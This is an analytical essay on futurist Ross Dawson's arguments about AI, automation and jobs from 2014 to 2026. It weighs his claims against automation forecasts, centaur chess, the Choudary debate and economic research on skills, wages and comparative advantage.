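# Ross Dawson on AI, jobs and the future of work

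## Before generative AI: robots, new jobs and human strengths, 2015 to 2021

Ross Dawson is an Australian futurist who advises and speaks to organizations about how technology and social change may alter their work. He runs a group of companies that includes a marketing firm and several start-ups, and his books include *Living Networks* and *Thriving on Overload*. According to *Ross Dawson*, a profile by the speakers' bureau Saxton, he has given keynotes and workshops in more than 30 countries for clients such as Google, IBM, PwC and Commonwealth Bank. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that machines will take over many tasks and some occupations, and that people will find other work if they build on abilities that machines lack. In *Future of work*, he writes that the outcomes some people fear "are not inevitable, if we take the right actions today".

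Automation means using a machine to do a task in place of a person. In *Vectors of Disruption*, Dawson (2018) used the word for AI and robotics at work, and expected automation and online platforms to cause most of the structural change in the economy. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task better or faster. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours to machines.

Treating a job as a set of tasks makes these effects easier to tell apart. A doctor reads research, examines patients and explains diagnoses. Software that searches the research automates part of the reading and augments the doctor. Whether it displaces anyone depends on whether the hospital uses the time saved to treat more patients or employs fewer doctors.

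Forecasts of automation depend heavily on whether they count tasks or whole jobs. A 2013 Oxford study estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in jobs at high risk of automation. Leslie Willcocks, an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics, replied in LSE's *No, Robots Aren’t Destroying Half of All Jobs* that machines could at present take over only about 9 per cent of whole jobs, and that employers might not automate even those.

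### The 40 per cent forecast

In June 2015 Dawson took up an Australian version of the Oxford estimate. It came from a chapter by Hugh Durrant-Whyte and four fellow researchers in *Australia's future workforce?* (2015), an essay collection from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA). They calculated that 40 per cent of Australian jobs had a high probability, above 0.7, of being susceptible to automation within 10 to 15 years. CEDA publicised this as almost five million jobs that computers would probably replace.

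The team's estimates came from a statistical classifier, not from observed job losses. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote the Oxford study, had labelled American occupations as automatable or not, based partly on a subjective view of where technology was heading. They had also described each occupation by nine features, covering qualities such as creativity, dexterity and negotiation. Durrant-Whyte's team matched the American job codes to Australian ones and trained the classifier on the American data to learn which features went with the "automatable" label. They then ran it on Australian occupations and weighted the results by the number of people who worked in each in November 2014. Just under 40 per cent of jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7, about 42 per cent were below 0.3, and the rest were in between.

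The result therefore depends on the original labels. If Frey and Osborne misjudged an occupation, the classifier would tend to repeat the mistake, and its good score on the American data shows only how well it reproduced their judgement. Durrant-Whyte's team also wrote that the data behind the figure took no account of new jobs. CEDA's *NEW REPORT OUT NOW* (2015) records that Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister, made the same point at the Sydney launch.

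Dawson wrote about the study the day it came out, under a headline that combined the Australian and American figures as 40 to 50 per cent of jobs "at risk of being lost to automation". He called the research excellent and did not object to its method. He focused on where the losses would fall. The maps showed mining regions at greater risk than the rest of the country, and the outskirts of Sydney at greater risk than its inner city. Dawson thought this suburb-level detail would start to give policymakers "real insight". The researchers were more cautious about their national map, which they called "very preliminary".

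The next morning he discussed particular occupations on the television programme *Sunrise*. In *Jobs of the future*, Dawson picked out sports referees as workers "on the verge of being automated". He reasoned that a referee sees a game from one position, while a system with many cameras and thousands of labelled examples of fouls could probably already judge better than most referees. He added that players and fans might not accept it. His argument covers only the task of deciding what happened. A referee also has to calm angry players and keep the game moving, and Dawson did not say what would do that instead.

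He expected design to "grow massively". He used the word broadly, to mean fitting technology to human beings, and gave the example of an emotional robot designer, who would shape how machines deal with people's feelings. He thought design would remain human work because it takes creativity and an understanding of what it is like to be a person.

### Three strengths and a chess example

Dawson had already set out the thinking behind these choices at the Australian Computer Society's youth festival in Melbourne, almost certainly on Thursday 9 October 2014. ARN's *ACS youth festival YITCON14 kicks off in Melbourne* (2014) lists him on the first day of a two-day event that ended on a Friday, and CIO's *Humans versus machines* (2014), dated 12 October, places the event in the same week. Dawson's *Mobile and design are shifting to the center of technology and work* (2014) gives the number of students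 and young professionals taking part as more than 1,000.

Dawson said that the number of jobs for people was not necessarily falling, but that the jobs were changing. *A positive view on the future of human work as intelligent machines* reproduces his account of three human strengths that gave him confidence. The first was deep expertise. He said a degree was out of date by the time a student received it, so young people should aim for world-class knowledge, ideally in two complementary fields such as business and data analytics, and keep it current by learning from the leading people in those fields. The second was relationships, at which machines were "not nearly as good", and the third was creativity, the ability to combine things read, dreamed or discussed into something new.

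The part about expertise is sensible careers advice for one student. It is a weaker reason to expect enough work for everyone, because only a few people in any field can be world-class. An account of employment as a whole has to include most people, who are competent but not world-class, and of Dawson's three strengths, relationships come closest to covering them.

Dawson used chess to show that people still added something to powerful machines. He reminded the audience that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but said that the best computers "can still be beaten by humans and computers working together" and that such teams played the best chess in the world.

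He had evidence for this. In 1998, Kasparov had introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a chess program, or engine. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best engines. Centaur players reported that they could tell where their own judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was stronger overall.

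In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish augmentation from synergy. A machine augments a human when the two together perform better than the human alone. They have synergy only when they also perform better than the machine alone. Dawson's claim about the best chess in the world requires synergy, not just the augmentation that a weak player easily gets from a good engine.

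Chess engines have improved a great deal since then. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine, describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and version 19 gained up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, which rates chess strength. Those results show that engines beat humans. Correspondence chess is a better test of whether a human still adds anything to an engine, because games can last for years and the rules allow engines, so any competitor can play as a centaur.

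Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, says he won earlier games, including one from 2017, with moves that the engines of the time could not find. Then engines built on neural networks arrived, and by 2023 strong events were regularly ending without a single win. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) attributes one of the wins behind his own title to an opponent's clerical error. The next world final finished in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins followed from the sudden death of one competitor. Ten players shared the title.

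No engine played alone in that final, so the draws don't show whether a centaur would still beat one. They do suggest that differences in human skill now rarely decide games at this level. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a person working with a far stronger machine has few chances to improve its moves and many to spoil them. Shoresh, however, simulated a team of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, and found high potential for synergy in principle. But a trained network with no chess expertise recognized the partners' relative advantages better than the expert did, which leaves a person's role in such a team uncertain.

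Dawson's statement was defensible in 2014 but no longer describes top-level chess. The same history better supports his broader view that human work shifts as machines improve. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament research in which chess ability mattered less once engines took part, while skill at choosing and tuning the engines mattered more.

### The Commonwealth Bank report

In 2017 Dawson applied his ideas to the whole Australian workforce in a report on the jobs and skills of the future. Dawson states in *Just launched* that Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's biggest employers, commissioned the report, and he wrote it with the bank's team. The introduction carries his name. Other pages describe the bank's hiring and values, and the advice to families includes opening a fee-free savings account for their children.

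The report's main forecast of decline is a single sentence, in which Commonwealth Bank and Dawson wrote that the numbers of some jobs, "such as fast food service and truck driving", were likely to fall rapidly in coming years. They gave no figure or end date. In January 2016 Dawson had told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that fast-food outlets would be the first in retail and hospitality to deploy robots. But in June 2015 he had written of "a very high degree of uncertainty" about how fast driverless cars would spread, because regulators would set the pace. The forecast about truck driving does not include that caution. The report's closest evidence was mining machinery in the Pilbara, in Western Australia, which workers operated from Perth, over 1,000 kilometres away. Removing the driver is much harder on a public highway than at a mine, which is a closed site under one operator.

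The report also gave employment figures that fit poorly with the 2015 study. Its list of growing occupations, taken from the Department of Employment, included general clerks, with 56,000 more jobs, and general sales assistants, with 44,500 more. Durrant-Whyte's team had expected jobs to disappear in administration and sales, among other areas. A few years of growth cannot refute a forecast that runs to 2030, but the figures show that an occupation with a high automation score can still grow.

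The report gave invented titles to five future jobs, and Dawson made a new list of this kind in 2024. A bionic interface designer would improve people's control of technology, first by voice and eventually by thought. A sense-maker would help executives and customers understand complex change. A data insights miner would find useful patterns in data and explain them. An emotional experience expert would design customer service that leaves people feeling good, and a health and fitness optimiser would track people's health and coax them into better habits. Some of these were new names for existing work. The bank was then hiring for "digital and analytics roles", which cover much of what the data miner would do.

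The titles were based on a distinction that Dawson has kept using between capabilities, which are lasting human qualities, and skills, which people can learn. The four capabilities were creativity, adaptability, relationships and learning, and the four skills were design, business, technology and analysis. The 2014 talk had included expertise among human strengths, but Dawson now replaced it with the readiness to acquire new expertise.

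Analysis is the doubtful skill on the list, because two years earlier Durrant-Whyte's team had named analysis roles as work for which machine learning was especially effective. Dawson and the bank allowed for this by defining the skill broadly, as insight, perspective and the ability to communicate well, but under that definition most of its value lies in explaining the analysis rather than doing it.

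Because the report forecast constant change and no jobs for life, it advised individuals to set aside time to plan, aim to excel in one or two areas, and ask whether those areas would still have value in five, 10 or 20 years. Families should help children enjoy learning for its own sake. Employers should hire flexible and empathetic people, offer them formal training, and design daily work so that they learn from it. The report also predicted that short "nano-degrees" would take over some of the role of long courses, and that software would judge people's abilities from their work. But a worker who accepts the forecast of constant change has little basis for judging which skills will have value in 20 years, and the report did not address who would pay for retraining when that judgment proved wrong.

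The bank called customer service "our most valued skill" on one of its pages and promised that it always would be. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and said calls were rising. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized to the staff and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles. Forty-five jobs are a tiny share of the bank's workforce, so the case is not evidence of AI's overall effect on employment. But the bank treated a bot that could answer some calls as if it could do the jobs, which illustrates the 2017 report's warning that companies will fail if they "simply try to eliminate some jobs and add others".

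### "Always exceed machines"

Dawson makes his case most strongly in an undated keynote, *How artificial intelligence can humanize work*. He accepts that machines now outperform people in dozens of domains, but says humans "will always exceed machines" in deep expertise, creativity and imagination, and relationships. He then asks how to design organizations in which "every job still remains" and machines support each one. As a forecast, this would contradict what he has said about referees and truck drivers, so it makes more sense as a goal for employers.

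The word "always" is harder to defend, because one exception is enough to disprove it, and chess again provides one. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They selected concepts that were absent from human play but that a person could learn, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who performed better afterwards. Both the expertise and the new ideas came from the machine. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, which most jobs lack, so the experiment does not show that machines will surpass people at law or nursing.

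In a television interview in January 2017, Dawson made the more modest point that people would go on doing some things themselves, such as cooking and driving, even when technology could do them. This argument rests on what people prefer, and it would hold however good the machines became. But such preferences create paid work only when people want someone else to do the work, as when a diner wants a human waiter, and not when they cook at home for pleasure.

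## Who gains when AI changes the tasks in a job: the 2024 debate with Sangeet Choudary

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ross Dawson published *Humans + AI* (2023), a one-page list of seven principles for combining people and AI in the same piece of work. Five are instructions: start from the outcome, decide which roles suit people and which suit AI, join the roles into a sequence, learn to use AI well, and keep experimenting as the technology changes. The other two are beliefs that the best use of AI is to amplify people's capabilities and that "everyone has unique and valuable abilities". The list doesn't cover pay or the number of jobs. Dawson was still recommending it in May 2026, in *Why AI won't take your job, don't treat AI agents like employees*.

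In April 2024, Dawson debated Sangeet Paul Choudary on his podcast. Choudary is co-author of *Platform Revolution*, a book about businesses such as Uber that match buyers with sellers. In Amplifying Cognition's *Sangeet Paul Choudary and Ross Dawson debate AI* (2024), the two men agreed that AI would take over tasks without wiping out professions such as law or consulting, but disagreed about who would earn more as a result. Choudary argued that an ability can be valuable without earning much if plenty of other people have it too.

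### How a skill loses its premium

AI skills now carry a skill premium, which is the extra pay that a scarce skill earns. In the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026), an Oxford researcher reports that British job advertisements offer candidates with AI skills 23 per cent more on average, and attributes the gap to a shortage of qualified people. If training catches up, the premium should shrink, even if the skills remain as useful.

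Choudary's example was the taxi driver. A driver who knew the city well once had an advantage over someone with only a licence and a car. Satellite navigation and Google Maps gave that knowledge to everyone, so passengers stopped caring who drove them. This made drivers more substitutable, meaning easier to replace with another person or a machine and get an equivalent result. Uber could then send whichever driver was free and set the price itself. In *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary*, Choudary adds that drivers lost the freedom to choose their work, because they had to accept rides without knowing the destination.

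The map augmented these drivers rather than replacing them. It helped the least experienced most, so the experienced ones lost their advantage. Augmentation can therefore lower a worker's pay, which challenges the view that it is the safe alternative to automation.

How AI affects a particular worker depends on which tasks the employer is really paying for. A writer writes, answers emails and attends meetings, but earns a premium mainly for the writing. That premium is unaffected if software schedules the meetings, but it shrinks if software drafts the articles, and more time for email is little compensation. Choudary advised the writer to reorganize the job around something still scarce, such as a following, good relationships or an unusual insight into a subject.

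Older tools also made skills common. Choudary's essay describes how the chainsaw let novices compete with loggers who had spent years mastering the axe. He thinks AI goes further because it learns. Doctors and lawyers protect their pay by learning throughout their careers, but when they work with an AI system, they may also produce the data that improves it. He cites Ping An Good Doctor, a Chinese telehealth service, and says that after years of training its model now beats doctors at many tasks. He gives no figures, and better performance on some tasks doesn't show that the service needs fewer doctors.

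### Dawson's replies

Dawson pointed out that some platforms supply people who are hard to replace, such as the film stars represented by Hollywood agencies. Choudary replied that ratings steer new work to people who are already highly rated, so the gap between the stars and those in the middle is typically tenfold, and joining a platform early can matter as much as skill.

They also disagreed about whether AI helps weaker workers most, as Choudary assumed. Dawson said the evidence was mixed. A study involving Boston Consulting Group had found that pattern, but one on forecasting had found no difference between strong and weak performers. He accepted Choudary's example, that generative AI helps a poor writer more than a good one. He expected the reverse for strategic decisions, because using the tools well requires some grounding in strategy, though he admitted this would be very difficult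 to measure. The May 2026 newsletter from Dawson and his team summarises a theoretical model that partly supports him. In the model, when workers differ in how well they use AI, the more capable users pull ahead. Some skilled people would then keep their premium, but inequality would grow, which was Choudary's larger worry.

Dawson then distinguished the effects of technology from those of bargaining power. Since about 1970, he said, the gains from American workers' rising productivity had gone increasingly to the owners of capital, and the reasons might include management decisions and government policy. Choudary agreed, but he was asking which workers share in the owners' gains. He called workers who do, such as Uber's engineers, "talent", and those who don't, such as its drivers, "labour".

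Dawson's point fits the taxi example better than Choudary acknowledged. Navigation software made local knowledge common, but Uber chose to hide destinations from drivers, and a regulator could forbid that practice.

Much of Choudary's argument also follows from how he defines talent and labour. If talent means work that brings unusually high returns to capital, people who drop out of that category will lose their premium. His forecast that most people will drop out needs evidence. He pointed to the polarization of the previous ten years and said that most people retrain more slowly than technology changes, but he also described his ideas about what happens inside organizations as hypotheses.

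Dawson and Choudary disagreed more clearly about relationships. Dawson had counted them among the main human strengths since 2014 and expected them to support pay because people like to deal with people. Choudary answered with the example of a nurse in an old people's home. The job is deeply human and will continue, but he thought an employer could easily replace one nurse with another, so the nurse could not bargain for higher pay. Someone who manages a big law firm's clients also depends on relationships, but can ask for higher pay because those relationships bring in money.

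Dawson replied that a richer society would choose to spend its surplus on care, personal trainers and other human services. Choudary didn't doubt that it would, but expected the trainer's brand to keep much of the money. Neither man gave wage figures. Nurses are harder to replace than the example implies, because their work requires qualifications, but a job that a machine can't do won't necessarily pay well.

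### Work redesign and the other nine

Dawson's main proposal was work redesign, by which he means regrouping tasks between people and AI instead of adjusting existing job descriptions. AI or cheaper suppliers would do the work that anyone can do, and the organization would build roles around what its people do best. Those people would keep learning, so they need not become less valuable as AI learns too.

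A worker can become more valuable when AI takes over part of a job, according to a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. The model assumes that every task in a job has to go well, so it multiplies the quality of each task to get output. Suppose a worker splits eight hours equally between two tasks, and each hour adds one point of quality. Output is 4 × 4, or 16. If AI then does one task at a quality of only 3, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and output rises to 3 × 8, or 24. The worker has become more valuable even though the AI does its task slightly worse than the worker did. The gain disappears if only one task in the job matters and AI can do it, as when a client pays a writer only for copy.

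More output per worker can also mean fewer workers. Choudary asked what an employer would do with "the remaining nine" if one person with AI could produce what ten used to. He expected them to drop from talent into labour, where they would have less access to training and professional contacts and would find it harder to move back up.

Dawson answered part of this by saying that demand for some products, above all software, could grow enough to keep all ten busy. He also argued that companies that use AI to complement their staff would attract talented people more easily than companies that use it to replace them. In a later interview, The Inner Game of Change's *Thriving In The Human+AI Change*, he predicted that the first kind of company would "absolutely outperform" the second. But competition for staff protects sought-after workers much more than those who are easy to replace, and Choudary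 was asking about the latter. Dawson did not say what would happen to the nine where demand fails to grow. By the end of the debate he accepted that a strong force was pushing people from talent towards labour, and claimed only "the possibility, at least, of a prosperous future of work".

Who redesigns the work also matters. Choudary argued that employees have influence when several teams depend on them, and that they lose some of that influence each time software takes over what they do for a team. The people who most need a new role would then have the least say in designing it. Dawson expected a minority of organizations to redesign work so that human abilities flourish, though he hoped the minority would be sizeable. In a newsletter from about March 2026, he wrote that many organizations said they were redesigning work, "but few are yet".

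Choudary's last point concerned AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by dividing it into tasks, carrying them out and adjusting the plan. When machines took over single tasks, people were still needed to combine the results. An agent could do that too. Dawson said he wanted to come back to this, but he didn't during the debate.

In SAP's *The Future of Work and How to Build the Adaptive Enterprise* in June 2025, Dawson described processes that include both human and AI agents, coordinated by a person, an AI or both. He thus conceded that coordination need not remain human work. He argued that delegating decisions to AI also creates jobs, such as auditing an algorithm for bias or checking decisions that affect customers, but he did not estimate how many. Asked whether agents would help employees or replace their work, he called it one of the "fundamental strategic choices" organizations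 have.

### Automate, augment or architect

Dawson now offers executives a scheme for making that choice. His *Building Humans + AI Organizations*, an undated page advertising a session for boards, names three paths for every role and process: automate, augment and architect. The page is probably recent, because it mentions his strategy software, Fraxios, which entered beta testing in May 2026. Dawson barely defines the paths on the page, and sells the method of deciding between them as part of the session. On a companion page, *Designing the Future of Work*, the third path is to "re-architect" work. In the SAP interview, he said he would do this by starting from the outcome and working backwards, instead of tweaking the existing process.

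One outcome he mentioned was a correctly processed invoice. A company could automate part of that work by having AI match each invoice to an order. It could augment a clerk by having AI collect the relevant emails when the two don't match. Or it could architect a new process, perhaps by moving the clerk to work with suppliers on preventing the errors.

Architecting can even loosen the idea of a fixed job. In *Ross Dawson on Levels of Humans + AI in Organizations*, Dawson (2025) recommended "fluid talent", in which AI matches people to tasks across a company. His example was Unilever's FLEX programme, which offers staff assignments of around six weeks in other parts of the business so they gain new skills.

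This looks rather like how Uber matches drivers to passengers. According to CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, which covers a later interview with Choudary, workers lose negotiating power once their work is standard enough for algorithms to allocate. An assignment could strengthen an employee's position if it builds a scarce skill, but one that merely fills a gap would leave the employee with weaker negotiating power, more like an Uber driver's.

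### When losing tasks raises pay

Dawson's scheme sorts work by how a company uses AI, which is not enough to predict a worker's pay. David Autor, an economist whose research on polarization Dawson had cited in the debate, and Neil Thompson add the missing distinction in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They divide an occupation's tasks into expert ones, which need specialized knowledge, and inexpert ones, which most workers could do. Removing the inexpert tasks leaves a harder job that fewer people can do, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. Removing the expert tasks lets more people do the job, so employment tends to rise and pay to fall.

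Accounting clerks lost inexpert tasks when software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with complex reconciliation and problem-solving. Over about 40 years their wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Scanners and stock systems took over expert tasks from inventory clerks, namely tracking and pricing, and left them mostly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 per cent and their numbers grew by 175 per cent.

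Autor and Thompson chose these two occupations because they illustrate the idea well, but they also analysed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary was in each task description. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a large shift, wages rose by 18 per cent. Other things were changing too. The growth of online shopping created warehouse jobs, for instance, and accounting clerks' average pay may have risen partly because the less expert clerks had left.

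The inventory clerks resemble Choudary's taxi drivers in that technology made the expert part of the job common, and pay fell without mass unemployment. But the accounting clerks show that this is not the general rule, so the framework does not support his claim that AI will erode the premium in the "vast majority" of jobs. Choudary also mainly counts the losses of people who already have the skill. If AI takes over diagnosis, Autor and Thompson expect downward pressure on doctors' pay, but nurse practitioners could earn more by taking on work that only doctors do now.

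Dawson is right that people can gain when AI takes over some of their tasks, and that the design of a job affects who gains. But his statement that AI takes away tasks and not jobs is too general, because the result depends on which tasks go. The question about the other nine also applies to the accounting clerks. Those who stayed earned more, but the number of jobs fell by about a third. Autor and Thompson note that the people who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not those whose expertise has lost its value.

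These gains last only as long as people keep the expert tasks. In an interview that WRKdefined published, Dawson said that humans "still shine" in tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot put into words. Autor and Thompson think this advantage has weakened because machine learning can acquire such knowledge from examples. They cite the brief success of human-machine chess teams as a warning and suggest that customer service may follow the same pattern, although AI tools there have so far helped junior staff learn the job faster. An accounting clerk who earns more because software does the filing could lose that gain once the software can also do the reconciliation.

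## The 2024 report: thirteen reasons to expect enough good jobs

In May 2024, a month after his debate with Choudary, Ross Dawson gathered his arguments about jobs into a short report, *Future Job Prosperity* (Dawson, 2024). It gives thirteen reasons for optimism, each in a few sentences, and cites no studies. Dawson calls prosperity "possible, perhaps even likely", which is more modest than his keynote claim that humans will "always exceed machines". On his website, under the same title, he adds the condition that "we do the right things today" and asks readers for counter-arguments. Several of the thirteen reasons are much bolder than his conclusion.

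### People working with AI

Dawson's first reason is that in almost all domains, people and AI together will produce "superior outcomes than either working individually". Like his claim about chess, this requires synergy and not just augmentation. On the web page he left out the comparison and wrote only of "superior outcomes", which could mean only that people do better with AI than without it. The difference matters for jobs because if an AI system does better alone than with a person, an employer who cares only about the result has no reason to keep the person on that task.

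Later in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a scale that makes different tests comparable, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), collaboration helped more when people started out better than the AI, and people often made results worse when the AI was already better.

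Generative AI has not reversed this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI. Leaving out the outliers cut the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Results also varied widely, so some teams do outperform both people and AI working alone. But an average shortfall is hard to reconcile with the claim about "almost all domains".

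The research gives more support to Dawson's advice about designing work than to his prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the first meta-analysis and found that AI explanations were associated with synergy when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and with losses when they did not. Both findings are correlations across experiments that differed in other ways.

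Dawson's second reason combines two claims about skill. He writes that AI usually helps lower-skilled workers most, which narrows the gap between them and the most skilled. He also expects people who use AI well to keep or even increase their skill premium. Choudary's taxi example shows why the two claims are hard to reconcile if "skill" means the same thing in both.

In the debate a month earlier, Dawson had called the evidence on the first claim mixed, and it still is. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites studies of coding, writing and customer support in which weaker workers gained more. It also cites studies of university debating and mathematics in which stronger students gained more, because they made better use of the AI's help or put in more effort.

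The paper's model, the one in Dawson's May 2026 newsletter, suggests how both claims could be true at different times. A worker's output depends on skill, effort and help from AI. More help reduces the effort a worker needs, but skill grows faster with effort and fades without it. Better AI can therefore raise output at first and lower it later, once workers have lost enough skill. This is more likely for new and advanced skills, which fade quickly, than for basic ones.

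Unreliable AI then separates workers by whether they can tell when it has failed. To put numbers on one of the paper's examples, suppose that AI completes a task 70 per cent of the time and contributes nothing otherwise. A worker's own effort costs 50 cents and is worth $1 if the AI has failed, but nothing if it has succeeded. A worker who can't tell good output from bad expects only 30 cents from that effort, so doesn't make it and gets little practice. A worker who can tell the difference makes the effort only when the AI has failed, gains $1 for 50 cents, and keeps practising. In the long run, workers can end up clustered at high and low levels of skill, with fewer in between.

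If the model is right, AI could narrow the gap at first and later reward those who can judge its work. Dawson would then be right about skilled users, but wrong to expect AI to keep "democratizing value creation". Aouad and colleagues proved their polarization result for one simple kind of production, so it shows that polarization can happen, but not how often. As remedies, they suggest extra training, lessons in evaluating AI output, and tools that deliberately leave the user some of the work.

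### Comparative advantage

Dawson's seventh reason is the most ambitious because it covers the case in which AI is "better than humans at every task". He argues that people would still have jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if another producer is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or hold 100 consultations, while a person can write one report or hold five consultations. The AI is 100 times as productive at reports but only 20 times as productive at consultations. If the person spends an hour holding five consultations, the AI saves three minutes, in which it can write five reports. The person could write only one report in that hour, so the person should do the consultations.

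But an employer would pay no more for the person's hour than for the three minutes of AI time it saves. If AI time costs $20 an hour, the person's hour is worth $1. If AI time costs $1,000 an hour, it is worth $50. The person has a role in both cases but could live on the pay only in the second. Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, makes the same distinction between having tasks to do and earning a living from them. His models include a case in which wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks.

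The argument therefore depends on the price of AI time. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay by the economist Noah Smith, gives a reason to expect that price to be high. Smith makes the same case as Dawson and also calls the good outcome "possible — perhaps even likely". Computing power is finite, and a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. In his example, a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Its owner should choose engineering, which leaves the medical work to a human doctor, even though an hour of her work produces only $200.

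Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is less hopeful about specialization. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. If only people did some of the essential tasks, those tasks would hold back growth, because the supply of human hours is fixed. AI would therefore do them too, and the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work would set the wage. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed. But as computing power grows, labour's share of all income falls towards zero, and most income goes to the owners of computers.

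People may not keep the work in which they have a comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) analyses jobs as sequences of steps and shows that it can be cheapest to give AI a step at which a person has the comparative advantage, because of how the neighbouring steps are done. For example, if AI already prepares each client's file before a consultation and writes the report afterwards, it may be cheaper for AI to hold the consultation too.

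Dawson acknowledges that comparative advantage has a limit, because taken to an extreme it is an argument about energy. He writes that people currently use energy far more efficiently than AI does, but that if this changed, regulation might have to guarantee people the resources "they need to compete". Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay illustrates the danger with horses, which were displaced partly because the land under their stables became worth more for other uses. A shortage of computer chips affects only AI, but AI and people both need energy and land. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either.

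Such limits would make AI time scarcer, which in the example would move the person's pay from $1 towards $50. But the regulation would then be supporting the wage, and comparative advantage would only determine who does which task. Human energy efficiency doesn't guarantee a living wage either, because workers have to pay for housing as well as the energy their bodies use.

This reason marks the main change in Dawson's thinking after generative AI appeared. From 2014 to 2017 he looked for abilities that machines lacked, such as creativity and skill with relationships. By 2024 he argued that jobs would survive even if machines had every ability that people have.

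### What people want from people

He kept the older argument as well. Dawson expects work with AI to draw out each person's most distinctive abilities (reason four), which will make workers harder to replace and protect their pay (reason five). He agrees with Choudary that how easily workers can be replaced affects their wages, but thinks they can make themselves harder to replace by specializing. He expects AI teaching tools to speed up this specialization. But the same tools can teach a rare ability to thousands of workers, which would make it common.

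The eleventh reason is emotional connection. Dawson thinks people expect it in health care, aged care and education, and businesses need it to keep their customers' trust. The twelfth reason, he writes, is that people will prefer books by human writers, human financial advisers and human waiters, and will pay more for them, even where machines equal or exceed human performance.

Chess is good evidence for this claim, though it no longer supports Dawson's early one about human-machine teams. Susskind points out that the game was more popular in 2022 than at any time since 1972, although computers had long outplayed every human. Spectators wanted to watch people test their limits. He adds that people also prefer human work when they find something beautiful because a person made it, or when they want help from someone who can feel their suffering and not just recognize it. He thinks AI has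 made no progress toward feeling suffering, so a dying patient may still want a human carer however capable the machines become.

Other preferences for human contact have already weakened. Susskind lists robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically, among the technologies that are replacing human contact, alongside self-service checkouts and online tax programs. Many customers evidently cared more about the result than about talking to someone, which counts against Dawson's example of the financial adviser. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

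Dawson writes that people already pay a premium for human service and that this premium will rise substantially, but he gives no figures. We also can't infer much about the number of jobs from a premium. Customers pay extra for hand-tailored suits, for example, but tailors make only a small share of the suits people wear.

Dawson left out a related reason that may be more durable. Susskind argues that people believe humans should do certain work, such as sentencing criminals, even if a machine would do it better. He expects this belief to last only where it doesn't depend on results. If people want a human judge because they think human judges are fairer, a fairer machine could change their minds.

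### New jobs and better learning

Dawson's third reason is that new jobs have always appeared faster than old ones disappeared. "The faster the pace of change, the more new jobs are created," he writes. He names ten, including telehealth nurse, AI auditor, cognitive enhancement coach and prompt engineer. Some resemble titles he invented in 2017. The bionic interface designer, for example, has become a neural interface designer.

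A prompt engineer writes instructions that get good results from an AI model. The job attracted attention in 2023 as a way into the industry that needed no programming. A year after Dawson listed it, Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, reported that a career once advertised at $200,000 a year had become a skill that everyone needed. TechSpot quoted Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the job site Indeed, as saying that employers rarely used the title and usually made prompting part of another role. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), a study of job advertisements from April 2025, noted that the role still had no standard definition.

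Prompting became a new task but not a lasting occupation, partly because models improved. One wrong job title out of ten doesn't refute a general claim about new work, but Dawson's list doesn't allow for the possibility that AI will also take over or simplify the work it creates.

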